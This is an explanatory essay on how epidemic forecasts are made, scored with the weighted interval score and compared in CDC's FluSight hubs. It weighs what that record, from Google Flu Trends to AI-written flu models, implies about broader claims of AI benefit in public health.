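# The track record of machine learning in epidemic forecasting, and what it says about claims of AI benefit

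## How epidemic forecasts are made, scored and compared

Epidemic forecasts predict, usually a few weeks ahead, how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die from an infectious disease. Health agencies publish them to help hospitals and officials prepare. Anyone can check a forecast against the outcome within weeks, and since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a public exercise that does this for influenza. Few other fields where people expect large benefits from AI have a comparable record. It runs from Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu activity from search queries, to the 2025–26 US flu season, when a Google system with AI-written models came first.

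A short-term forecast gives probabilities for different outcomes. In early December 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a likely range of 14,200 to 53,300 new admissions nationally for the week ending December 19. Such a range summarizes more detailed forecasts, in which each team submits 23 quantiles for each state and each week ahead. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling at or below. For example, if a team's 0.9 quantile for Ohio is 800 admissions, the team estimates a 90% chance of 800 or fewer. The 0.5 quantile is the median. The other 22 form 11 intervals in pairs. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles bound the 50% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound the 95% interval.

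A scenario projection estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as how many admissions would follow if a new strain spread and few people took the vaccine. Modelers use scenarios for longer periods because, as the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub (2025) explains, even the best transmission models struggle beyond three or four weeks, when policy, behavior and chance events can change the course of an epidemic. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes the agency's yearly outlook, published each August, as potential scenarios for planning. Nobody can score a scenario as strictly as a forecast, because its conditions may never occur. Outbreak detection is a separate task. It involves deciding whether something unusual has begun, often before there is any series of counts to extend. Its typical errors are missed outbreaks and false alarms, and a model's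 skill at predicting next week's flu admissions is weak evidence of how well it would avoid either.

### Forecast hubs

A forecast hub is a public platform that collects forecasts from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcome, then scores and combines them. CDC's FluSight, the longest-running hub, has operated every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when little flu circulated. At first, teams predicted the share of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness. The COVID-19 pandemic changed who sought outpatient care and added a second virus with similar symptoms, so from 2021–22 teams instead predicted hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The scoring rule also changed, as *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* describes, so scores are hard to compare across FluSight's whole history.

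According to its documentation, CDC's RSV Forecast Hub, which covers respiratory syncytial virus, collects forecasts in the same quantile format as the flu and COVID-19 hubs. The forecasts run from the week before submission to three weeks after it, and the planned common deadline is 11 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesdays. Submissions go into a public repository, where outsiders can inspect them later. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams submitted 53 models that season, and 39 met the conditions for scoring, which include submitting at least 75% of the requested forecasts. Newer hubs have copied the design. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which covers metropolitan areas, scores forecasts during the season and commits in advance to a plan for evaluating them at the end.

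This arrangement is useful for judging claims about AI mainly because a model's developer doesn't choose the targets, the dates or the scoring method.

### Model families

A mechanistic model represents how infection spreads. Predictive Science, a company that takes part in FluSight, uses one that divides the population into people who are susceptible, infectious, and recovered or hospitalized. Infectious people infect susceptible ones at a rate that depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible. The company lets this number vary over time, finds parameter values that fit the hospital admissions reported so far, and runs the model forward with many of those values to get a range of outcomes. Such a model can forecast a peak before the data show one, because its infections eventually fall as fewer people remain susceptible.

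Statistical models extend patterns in past data with a fixed and usually simple formula. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, used an autoregression as one component of its 2024–25 flu forecast. The autoregression computed future hospital admissions from admissions and emergency department visits one and two weeks earlier, without representing infection or immunity. Delphi found that data on emergency department visits improved its score more than data on Google symptom searches or wastewater did.

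A machine learning model largely learns the form of the relationship between predictors and outcome from data. One Health Trust's *Respiratory Illness Forecasts* come from a neural network with two parts. One compresses past admissions, weather and other predictors into a numerical summary, and the other turns this summary into a probabilistic forecast. The training data include hospitalization records from 12 hospital systems across the United States. Machine learning and statistical models overlap, since a large enough regression with many predictors can be as flexible as a small neural network.

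An ensemble combines several models, which can come from any family. A team may build its own ensemble, and the hub then builds another from all the teams' entries.

These labels are less precise than they look in a results table. For the *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, CDC assigned them by searching each team's description of its method for keywords, then asked the teams to review the results. A model was labeled mechanistic if its description included "SIR", "compartment" or "renewal". It was labeled AI and machine learning if the description included "neural", "random forest", "lightGBM" or "Bayesian". It was labeled statistical if the description included "ARIMA", "regression" or "random walk", or had no mechanistic or machine learning keyword. A model could have several labels. "Bayesian" is an odd keyword for machine learning, because it describes a way of estimating the parameters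 of any model, including a mechanistic one like Predictive Science's. Labeling has also varied between reports. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis and colleagues, 2024) listed SGroup-RandomForest only as an ensemble, although random forests are a standard machine learning method. CDC included the labels in its 2023–24 report for reference and did not use them in any analysis. Comparisons of "AI models" with "statistical models" based on such labels can support only broad conclusions.

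### The baseline

Every hub needs a deliberately simple forecast to compare the others against. FluSight's baseline uses last week's reported admissions as its median for every week ahead, a method forecasters call persistence. To get the intervals, CDC collects all past week-to-week changes in a state and includes each with both a plus and a minus sign, so that rises and falls are equally likely. It then smooths the resulting distribution and centers it on last week's value.

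Current flu numbers show why such a crude rule is hard to beat one week ahead. Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a page that tracks CDC's hospital data, gives 17,955 admissions for the week ending November 28, 2026, up 75% in three weeks. That is roughly 20% a week, about as fast as flu admissions climb in an ordinary season. If that pace held, persistence would fall short by about 3,700 admissions after one week, or 17% of the outcome, and by about 13,500 after three weeks, or 43%. In flatter stretches the one-week gap shrinks to a few percent, and part of that is noise that no model can predict. To beat persistence, a model has to close this small gap without adding errors of its own, and a model with many estimated parameters has many sources of error. Mathis and colleagues found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline over the 2021–22 season.

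How good a forecasting model looks also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater data in disease forecasting, compared its models with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and errors. A model that is 20% better than a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest observed value, may be no better than a well-tuned ARIMA model. To judge what machine learning adds, it should be compared with the best alternative already available, which is often an ensemble that combines forecasts from several models.

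### How an ensemble is built, and why it helps

The FluSight ensemble gives every eligible model the same weight. For each place, week and quantile, CDC takes the median of the submitted values. Suppose five models have median forecasts of 80, 95, 100, 110 and 400 admissions. The ensemble's value is 100, and it would still be 100 if a bug made the last model produce 4,000. The mean of the original five is 157, because the 400 raises it above the other four forecasts.

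Besides protecting against outliers, combining models lets some of their errors cancel, which is easiest to see with a plain average. If *n* models have no shared bias and make independent errors of typical size σ, some will be too high when others are too low, and their average will have a typical error of σ/√*n*. If 25 such models are each off by about 20 admissions, their average will be off by about 4.

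Real models are not independent, since they learn from the same hospital reports and miss the same surprises. When the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the typical error of the average becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, the same 25 models give an error of about 14 instead of 4, and adding a thousand more would barely reduce it. Medians behave in much the same way. The formula explains why ensembles do well in ordinary weeks and why they are known to do worse when an epidemic turns sharply, since most members then err in the same direction and their errors cancel little. It also means that a new model can improve an ensemble without being its most accurate member, if its errors differ from those of the other models.

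### The weighted interval score

A score for probabilistic forecasts has to take account of two things, how close the forecast came and how much certainty it expressed. The usual choice is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It starts from the score of a single interval. Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of an interval that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The interval score is

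$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where **1**(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are penalties that apply only if the outcome falls below or above it, and they grow with the distance of the miss. Lower is better.

The factor 2/α means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes 40 points of penalty if the outcome lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the chance of such an outcome is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that an honest 95% interval leaves above its upper end. A forecaster who widens the interval to look safe, or narrows it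 to look sharp, can therefore expect a worse score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. An earlier FluSight score, which gave credit for near misses within a fixed tolerance, was not proper.

The WIS combines the median *m* with *K* intervals:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With all 11 intervals, the weighted interval score closely approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a full probability distribution and the outcome. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. This set-up has become standard well beyond the hubs. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same intervals and weights.

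An example with only two intervals can be worked by hand. A model forecasts a median of 100 admissions, with a 50% interval of 90–110 and a 95% interval of 70–140. The baseline uses last week's count of 90 as its median, with a 50% interval of 80–100 and a 95% interval of 60–130. The actual count is 120.

| Part of the score | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median: ½ × distance to outcome | ½ × 20 = 10 | ½ × 30 = 15 |
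| 50% interval: 0.25 × (width + 4 × miss) | 0.25 × (20 + 40) = 15 | 0.25 × (20 + 80) = 25 |
| 95% interval: 0.025 × (width + 40 × miss) | 0.025 × 70 = 1.75 | 0.025 × 70 = 1.75 |
| Sum | 26.75 | 41.75 |
| WIS: sum ÷ 2.5 | **10.7** | **16.7** |

A forecast's WIS gets worse when its intervals are too wide or too narrow. If the model's median stays at 100 but its intervals widen to 60–140 and 20–200, its WIS rises to 13.8. If the intervals instead narrow to 98–102 and 95–105, the WIS rises to 17.7, which is worse than the baseline's score even though the model's median is better.

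The WIS gives a fairly mild penalty to a forecast that misses badly. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of an outcome that turned out to be 190, a flatter one centered near 60 and a narrower one centered near 80. The flatter forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which FluSight used in earlier years and which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because it gave slightly more probability to extreme values. The narrower forecast does better on the WIS, where lower is better, because more of its probability lay closer to 190. It scored 88.9, against 105.3 for the flatter one, according to Bracher and colleagues' *Correction* (2022). The WIS ranking seems reasonable for a hospital planning its beds, since the narrower forecast would have prompted more preparation. Bracher and colleagues allow that the harsher logarithmic score may be the better choice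 if a single badly wrong forecast can do great damage.

### Relative WIS, coverage and the log scale

A WIS of 10.7 is hard to interpret by itself because scores tend to be larger where the counts being forecast are larger, as in California compared with Wyoming. Evaluators therefore divide a model's WIS by that of the persistence baseline, which repeats last week's number. In the example, the relative WIS is 10.7 ÷ 16.7, or 0.64, so the model's penalty was 36% smaller than the baseline's. A value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

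A season-long score must account for missing forecasts, because a team that skipped the hardest weeks would otherwise look good. Mathis and colleagues compared each pair of models by their average scores on the forecasts both had submitted, combined the resulting ratios for each model and rescaled them so that the baseline equals 1. For 2023–24, CDC used a simpler method, dividing the geometric mean of a model's scores by the geometric mean of the baseline's scores on the corresponding forecasts. A relative WIS of 0.75 therefore has a slightly different meaning in each report, and small differences between seasons deserve little weight.

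Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. For 95% intervals it should be about 95%. Much lower coverage means the forecasts are overconfident, and much higher coverage means the intervals are wider than they need to be. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) missed the season's peak. It gave a range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending December 27, and there were more than 40,000. One miss doesn't show whether forecasts are well calibrated, so evaluators calculate coverage over many places and weeks. Coverage alone is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a team could get full coverage by submitting intervals from zero to a million. In the worked example, the model and the baseline have identical coverage, since for both the outcome falls outside the 50% interval and inside the 95% interval, yet their scores differ by more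 than a third.

CDC now computes the WIS on the natural logarithms of the forecasts and the counts. On the original scale, large states and peak weeks dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defended this in 2021, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The log scale penalizes the two errors equally, because both forecasts are half the outcome. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, including Bracher, argues for using logarithms. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so an error in the logarithm corresponds to an error in the growth rate, which is what a forecaster is really trying to predict. The error can also be read as a relative error, and scoring on the log scale gives small and large places a similar influence on the result.

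Using the log scale changes how much each kind of mistake counts. If 100 people enter hospital, forecasts of 50 and 150 are equally wrong on the original scale, but on the log scale the low forecast has the larger error, 0.69 against 0.41. Bosse and colleagues found in European COVID-19 forecasts that log scoring gives more weight to missing the start of a wave and less to missing the decline after a peak. For the two forecasts in the table, the change of scale makes little difference, giving a relative WIS of 0.61 instead of 0.64. It made a large difference for one mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins University in 2022–23, whose relative WIS was 1.88 on the original scale, far worse than the baseline, and 0.82 on the log scale, clearly better than the baseline. Most models' scores changed much less, and Mathis and colleagues found the same five models at the top on both scales.

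### Live tests, retrospective tests and data revisions

In a live, or prospective, test, teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In a retrospective test, researchers run a model on past periods whose outcomes they already have, as *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) did for 2022 to 2024. Retrospective tests are easy to run and can cover many seasons, but they allow information leakage, the use of information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Researchers may keep the model design that happened to suit the test years, or give the model corrected data. Hospitals report late and fix mistakes, and the resulting data revisions change counts after they are first published. When CDC issued its forecast of December 2, 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week in 33 states. Most revisions are small.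 Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates to state-level counts in 2021–22, and 83% in 2022–23, changed the number by fewer than 10 admissions. Larger revisions matter because a live forecaster starts from the provisional count, while hubs score against a later version. A retrospective test that starts from the later version removes part of the difficulty, as happened in a published result for Google's AI-written models. Researchers can guard against this by archiving each week's data as they stood and giving the model only that week's copy, but they can still make design choices after seeing the outcomes.

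## Three views of what the forecasting record shows about AI benefits

Promoters of AI for epidemics promise earlier warning, better use of vaccines and hospital beds, and fewer deaths, but seldom a better weighted interval score. Forecast hubs have tested only a small part of these promises, and people can draw quite different conclusions about the rest from the hubs' results.

### What people promise

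Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts the largest benefits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects reliable "prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease" within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, by which he means systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Most of the gain would come from AI that designs and runs experiments, which he guesses could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that time. The essay mentions epidemic modeling only in a passage about getting treatments to poor countries. Modelers already help plan eradication campaigns, and Amodei thinks it very likely that smarter-than-human systems could do this better. He adds that his list of medical predictions is not based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

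Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the World Health Organization, are more guarded. In *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, published in *Nature*, they argue that improving disease control with AI "could save lives and reduce the burden of infectious disease". They expect the benefit to come mainly from better decisions. AI methods could cut a model's running time from weeks to hours, so officials could compare more options while an outbreak is still growing. Forecasts could help hospitals plan capacity, and a system trained on simulated outbreaks could recommend control measures, with people making the final choice.

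Others promise earlier warning. Noura Al Ghaithi's opinion article in TechRadar, *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak* (2026), ran under the line "AI can catch the next outbreak before it spreads". It opens with health workers in Zambia who entered patients' symptoms in a mobile app. That is outbreak detection, which no flu hub scores. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre makes a smaller claim in *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026). In exploratory research, AI helped to gather scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review, and the centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. Faster reading brings earlier warning only if reading is causing the delay. If a clinic takes three weeks to report its first cases, software that saves analysts two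 days of reading would bring the warning forward only slightly.

Google's claim is the easiest to check. In *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, Zahra Shamsi (2026) announced that the company's system had forecast flu hospital admissions better than any other in CDC's evaluation. This is a claim about accuracy, and it does not establish whether any patient did better as a result.

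### Crediting the benefit

This section reconstructs three views of how far the forecasting record should raise or lower confidence in the larger promises made for AI. The authors named hold some of the premises, but none of them makes any of these arguments in full, and those who write only about forecasting take no position on how governments should weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

On the crediting view, a projected benefit deserves to count at close to its stated size:

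1. The fairest test of a forecasting method is a live one run by somebody other than the developer.
2. In the 2025–26 FluSight season, which was such a test, a system with AI-written models came first of 39, ahead of the ensemble that CDC relies on.
3. It got there quickly, in the season in which Google began submitting flu forecasts.
4. Software that writes good models makes scarce expertise cheap, so places that never had a modeling team could have good forecasts.
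5. When a technology passes fair tests, improves fast and gets cheaper, further gains are likely, including in neighboring tasks such as outbreak detection and planning.

Google's own researchers make the claim about speed. Google Research says a team first ran AI-written models on past COVID-19 hospitalizations, where they matched or beat existing tools, then extended the work to influenza and RSV and began submitting live forecasts every week. Winning so early is notable because experience usually seems to help. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately, though the link was statistically significant in only four seasons and may be partly due to weak teams dropping out. Still, if AI can substitute for some of that experience, a health department without modelers could soon have forecasts as good as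 those of an established university group.

The premise about cost holds better for rich countries than for poor ones. Kraemer and colleagues point out that only large technology companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, and that disease data are scarcest in some of the places that most need help. Where hospitals do not report weekly counts, even a cheap model has little data to train on.

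The step from success in one task to success in neighboring ones is the most doubtful, and Amodei, though optimistic about AI, gives one reason why. He lists missing data and intrinsic complexity among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, and writes that even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. If epidemics behave like chaotic systems beyond a few weeks, progress in forecasting will level off however good the software becomes.

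Amodei's forecast for medicine also depends little on forecast hub results. He complains that people misread him as describing a tool for analyzing data, when he means AI that does nearly everything biologists do. Flu forecasting is data analysis, so a win in FluSight adds little support for his prediction about infectious disease, and repeated losses would not have weakened it much.

### Discounting the benefit

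On the discounting view, the same projected benefit should lose much of its stated size until somebody produces evidence for it:

1. Developers choose which results to announce, and they tend to choose retrospective tests and weak comparators.
2. In epidemic forecasting, announced gains have repeatedly shrunk when other people compared the methods with simple rules on new data, as happened with Google Flu Trends.
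3. Officials have sometimes acted on forecasts that proved badly wrong, so the failures had costs of their own.
4. Most new claims come with the same kind of evidence that the old ones had.
5. How the earlier claims fared is therefore the best first guess at how the new ones will fare.

Much of the evidence comes from the pandemic. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024) found that about two-thirds of the models CDC listed failed to beat a persistence forecast, while about one-third failed to beat a straight-line trend, so the seemingly more naive rule was harder to beat. The study also warned that displaying such models on official websites gives them unearned authority.

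The study measured the average percentage error of single-number forecasts. This measure is known to favor models that err on the low side, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be 300% too high. The study also found ensembles no better than other approaches. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024) scored about 9.7 million probabilistic forecasts from 24 teams with the weighted interval score and found that ensembles did better. The two studies cover overlapping material, and at least some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring.

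How much to discount claims of AI benefit also depends on which past forecasts one counts. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that most models in a live German exercise beat simple benchmarks. In the 2025–26 FluSight season, CDC found that 12 of 39 models consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, a much stricter test than beating it on average. Someone who judges by the early COVID-19 models will expect most new methods to fail, but the German season suggests that most will beat at least a simple benchmark. Many of the models that failed in 2020 and 2021 were mechanistic or statistical, so their failures are evidence about how hard epidemics are to forecast, and only indirectly about AI.

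### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasting

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) makes the bluntest case against epidemic forecasting, much of it by listing failed predictions. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. Modelers of swine flu predicted 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and 457 people died. Predictions of human deaths from mad cow disease ranged from 50 to 150,000, and the actual toll was near the low end. Models of daily COVID-19 deaths did badly even one day ahead. Ioannidis and colleagues blame poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. They also argue that the errors did harm, because hospitals kept wards empty for patients who mostly never came, while people with heart attacks stayed away.

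The Georgia figure was about 26 times too high, and even the low end of the swine flu range was nearly seven times the actual toll, but the range for mad cow disease failed mainly because it was too wide to plan with. A list of failures also cannot show what share of forecasts failed. That share is needed to set a discount, and a hub that keeps every submission can supply it. The article also dates from June 2020, when there were only the first months of the pandemic to judge by.

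Ioannidis and colleagues want to improve forecasting rather than abolish it, and they admit that one of them also published a failed forecast. They ask modelers to give full probability distributions, publish data and code, and keep checking their models against outcomes in real time. FluSight does much of this. Their article, which is about COVID-19 models in general and does not discuss AI, is therefore a good reason to discount a model that nobody has tested live, but a poor reason to discount one that has just come first in a live test.

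The published reply took a different line from most defenses of forecasting. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because the size of a pandemic is not the sort of quantity for which a single predicted number makes sense. The probability that a pandemic kills at least *x* people falls, for large *x*, roughly as

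$$P(X \ge x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. A pandemic 100 times as deadly is 10,000 times as rare when α is 2, but only 10 times as rare when α is 0.5. When α is 1 or less, the distribution's average is infinite, and averages of past data never converge. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier estimated an α below 1 from 72 historical pandemics. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends so heavily on a few extreme events that the historical average is of little use.

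Exponential growth offers one explanation for the fat tail. If cases multiply by *e*ʳ over some period, and the total growth *r* is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, then

$$P(e^r \ge x) = P(r \ge \ln x) = e^{-\lambda \ln x} = x^{-\lambda}.$$

Ordinary uncertainty about growth therefore produces a fat tail in the number of cases, with α equal to λ. When Taleb and colleagues simulated a million values with λ = 0.5, a single value dominated the rest.

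The same arithmetic shows why the argument has less force against weekly forecasts. Suppose an epidemic grows by 25% a week and a modeler assumes 20%. The true count is 18% above the forecast after four weeks and nearly three times the forecast after 26. The resulting forecast error stays small enough over a few weeks for hospitals to plan around and for evaluators to score, but it may not over half a year in a new pandemic.

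Ioannidis and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the argument that the attack on point forecasts was a straw man, since serious modelers already use whole distributions. They also called the 72 pandemics a hopelessly biased sample, because thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths might have left no record. Taleb and colleagues answered that their data probably include most pandemics of that size, and that random subsets of 30 give similar values of α. Random subsets are a good check against random gaps, but a weaker one against the gap Ioannidis and colleagues describe, in which historians mainly missed the smaller outbreaks. However, an estimate that relies on the largest events should not depend much on those smaller outbreaks.

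The statistician Andrew Gelman conceded in a 2020 blog post, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, that whole distributions are "really hard" to forecast. His added "(Some)" is a fair correction to the original title. Taleb and colleagues thought the problem was worse than Gelman did, because a distribution built from past observations will miss the extremes that matter most.

Taleb and colleagues disagreed most sharply with Ioannidis and colleagues about what counts as a failed forecast. If a frightening forecast leads people to stay at home, the deaths it predicted may not occur, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that the forecast can no longer be judged by its accuracy. They read Anthony Fauci's statement in June 2020 that US infections could reach 100,000 a day as a warning about what could happen without action. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that modelers could use this defense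 to excuse any miss. Both sides have a point, and how much it matters depends on the disease. Few people change their plans because of a flu admissions forecast, so FluSight's scores are a reasonable measure of skill. In a new pandemic, when governments close schools because of projections, a forecast's accuracy is much harder to interpret.

### Judging each claim separately

A third answer is to give neither general credit nor a general discount:

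1. Hubs test one task, predicting counts a few weeks ahead for familiar diseases in places with regular reporting.
2. Most of the promised benefits depend on other tasks, such as noticing a new disease, choosing control measures or designing a vaccine.
3. Success or failure in one task is informative about another only so far as the two need the same data and skills and go wrong for the same reasons.
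4. Even an accurate forecast helps nobody unless it leads someone to act differently and with better results.
5. Each claimed benefit therefore needs evidence of its own, and should gain or lose little from results elsewhere.

Kraemer and colleagues come closest to this position. They assess AI's promise task by task, and in early 2025 the tasks stood at very different stages:

| Task | What AI might add | Stage in early 2025 |
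|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Faster and more accurate estimates of future cases | Ensembles in standard use for flu and COVID-19; large pretrained time-series models available but not yet in use |
| Scenario modeling | Perhaps little, since mechanistic models better capture the effect of interventions | Methods exist but need adapting to each application |
| Surveillance | More useful data for the money | Early research, little use in practice |
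| Analysis of pathogen genomes | Better vaccine design and earlier notice of dangerous variants | Early research |
| Public health decisions | Better choices, learned from interaction with people | Theoretical |

They concluded that there was not yet definitive evidence for choosing AI over existing approaches, and noted that simpler AI methods did not consistently beat mechanistic models. Google's later live result supplies part of the missing evidence for the first row of the table, but almost none for the other four. The Joint Research Centre makes a similar distinction within a single task, separating exploratory research on outbreak reports from use in real surveillance.

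Someone who applied this rule strictly would learn very little from experience, since every new claim differs in some way from those already tested. The problem is worst for the benefits people care about most. Taleb and colleagues write that "evidence follows and never precedes rare impactful events". They meant that governments should take precautions against a new disease before people die from it, but the remark also applies to benefits. Nobody can test in advance, under live conditions, whether an AI system would help stop the next pandemic. Someone who insisted on direct evidence would give the system no credit for that benefit, which seems wrong if it had already done well in several smaller outbreaks. So people who judge claims separately still have to decide how much the evidence from one task applies to another, and they may disagree about that as much with each other as with anyone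 else.

### Questions that divide the views

Much depends on how one weighs a single winning season against a long run of modest results. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently ahead and that CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. In 2025–26 the ensemble fell to seventh. If AI-written models stay ahead of the ensemble for several more seasons, and for other diseases too, the history of disappointing methods will become a poor guide to this one. If they return to middling ranks, 2025–26 will look like the kind of good year that other teams have had. The margin is also more informative than the rank, because a model can come first by very little.

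Average accuracy may also hide failure in the weeks that matter most. In a season of 26 weekly forecasts, a model could be 15% better than its rivals in 22 quiet weeks and no better in the four around the peak, and still rank first. Those four weeks are when a hospital most needs to know how many beds to open. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Schienle describes a milder failure in Germany, where many models predicted that severe respiratory infections would start to fall in late January, but the peak came in mid-February. The argument for a large AI benefit depends on the new systems doing better at such moments, and in diseases with no past seasons to learn from.

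The benefit of a forecast also depends on what its users would have done without it, which accuracy scores don't measure. If a hospital would call in extra nurses at the first sign of a rise in cases, with or without a model, a more accurate forecast doesn't help it. But even a slightly better forecast could greatly help a hospital that has to book those nurses two weeks ahead. Kraemer and colleagues say that turning better models into effective policy requires much more than a good fit to data, and that showing an improvement in policy decisions remains a notable challenge. Ioannidis and colleagues go further and believe that acting on bad forecasts left some patients worse off.

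The views differ most on how far these results generalize. AI has also led a live test outside flu. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's hurricane model was predicting storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, for the second season running. Someone inclined to credit AI's benefits can see a pattern in the flu and hurricane results. However, people's response to a forecast can change the course of an epidemic, but not of a storm. Hurricane tracks and flu admissions also both have long records to learn from and outcomes that arrive within days or weeks, which most of the promised benefits lack. Success in both is fairly good evidence about similar tasks, such as forecasting RSV admissions, but much weaker evidence that AI will spot an unknown virus in a rural clinic.

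## Have machine learning models beaten baselines and ensembles in live tests?

In recent live tests, machine learning models have often beaten simple baselines. In three of the last four US flu seasons, at least one also scored better than the ensemble that CDC publishes, but it was a different one each time. Their earlier record was weaker, and the most famous early attempt to estimate flu from large amounts of data produced large errors.

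### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used search queries to estimate current levels of influenza-like illness, a task forecasters call nowcasting. It was meant to fill the gap left by CDC's figures on outpatient visits, which arrived one to two weeks late.

Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and CDC described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took the 50 million most common US search queries and tested how closely the weekly use of each one had followed CDC's figures in nine regions since 2003. Then they added the best-matching queries together one at a time and found that the fit was best with 45. If *Q* is the share of all searches that used one of the 45 queries, and *I* is the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, the model was

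$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}.$$

This is a statistical model with only two numbers to estimate, but the team could also fit it to the data by choosing which 45 of 50 million queries to use. On later weeks held back from the fitting, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures.

Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009. Some of the search queries it used had probably tracked winter as much as flu. Google rebuilt the model that autumn, but in the 2012–13 season the new version overestimated flu, with a peak about twice as high as the CDC's.

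In *The Parable of Google Flu* (*Science*, 2014), David Lazer and colleagues showed that the errors went well beyond these two episodes. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. The paper gave two main reasons. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, many queries were bound to match the flu curve by chance. Google's team even had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed.

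They then compared Google Flu Trends with a simple projection that accounted for the time of year and used CDC's own data, which were available only after a two-week delay. The projection had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.232, a quarter lower than the projection alone. The searches were therefore useful as an addition to the official data, but Google had used them as a replacement.

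### Model types over ten flu seasons

CDC launched its flu challenge in 2013 and encouraged the 11 teams in the first season to use Twitter posts, search data and web surveys. Early results were fairly good. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* reports that more than half of the models in a comparison covering 2010 to 2017 beat a baseline made from the average of past seasons. At short horizons, that baseline is easier to beat than persistence because it ignores the current season. A model that simply starts from last week's figure has a large advantage over it.

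*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* compares model types over ten seasons. In the six seasons up to 2019–20, when teams predicted outpatient visits, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models. In the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, when teams predicted hospital admissions, no type consistently did better than the others.

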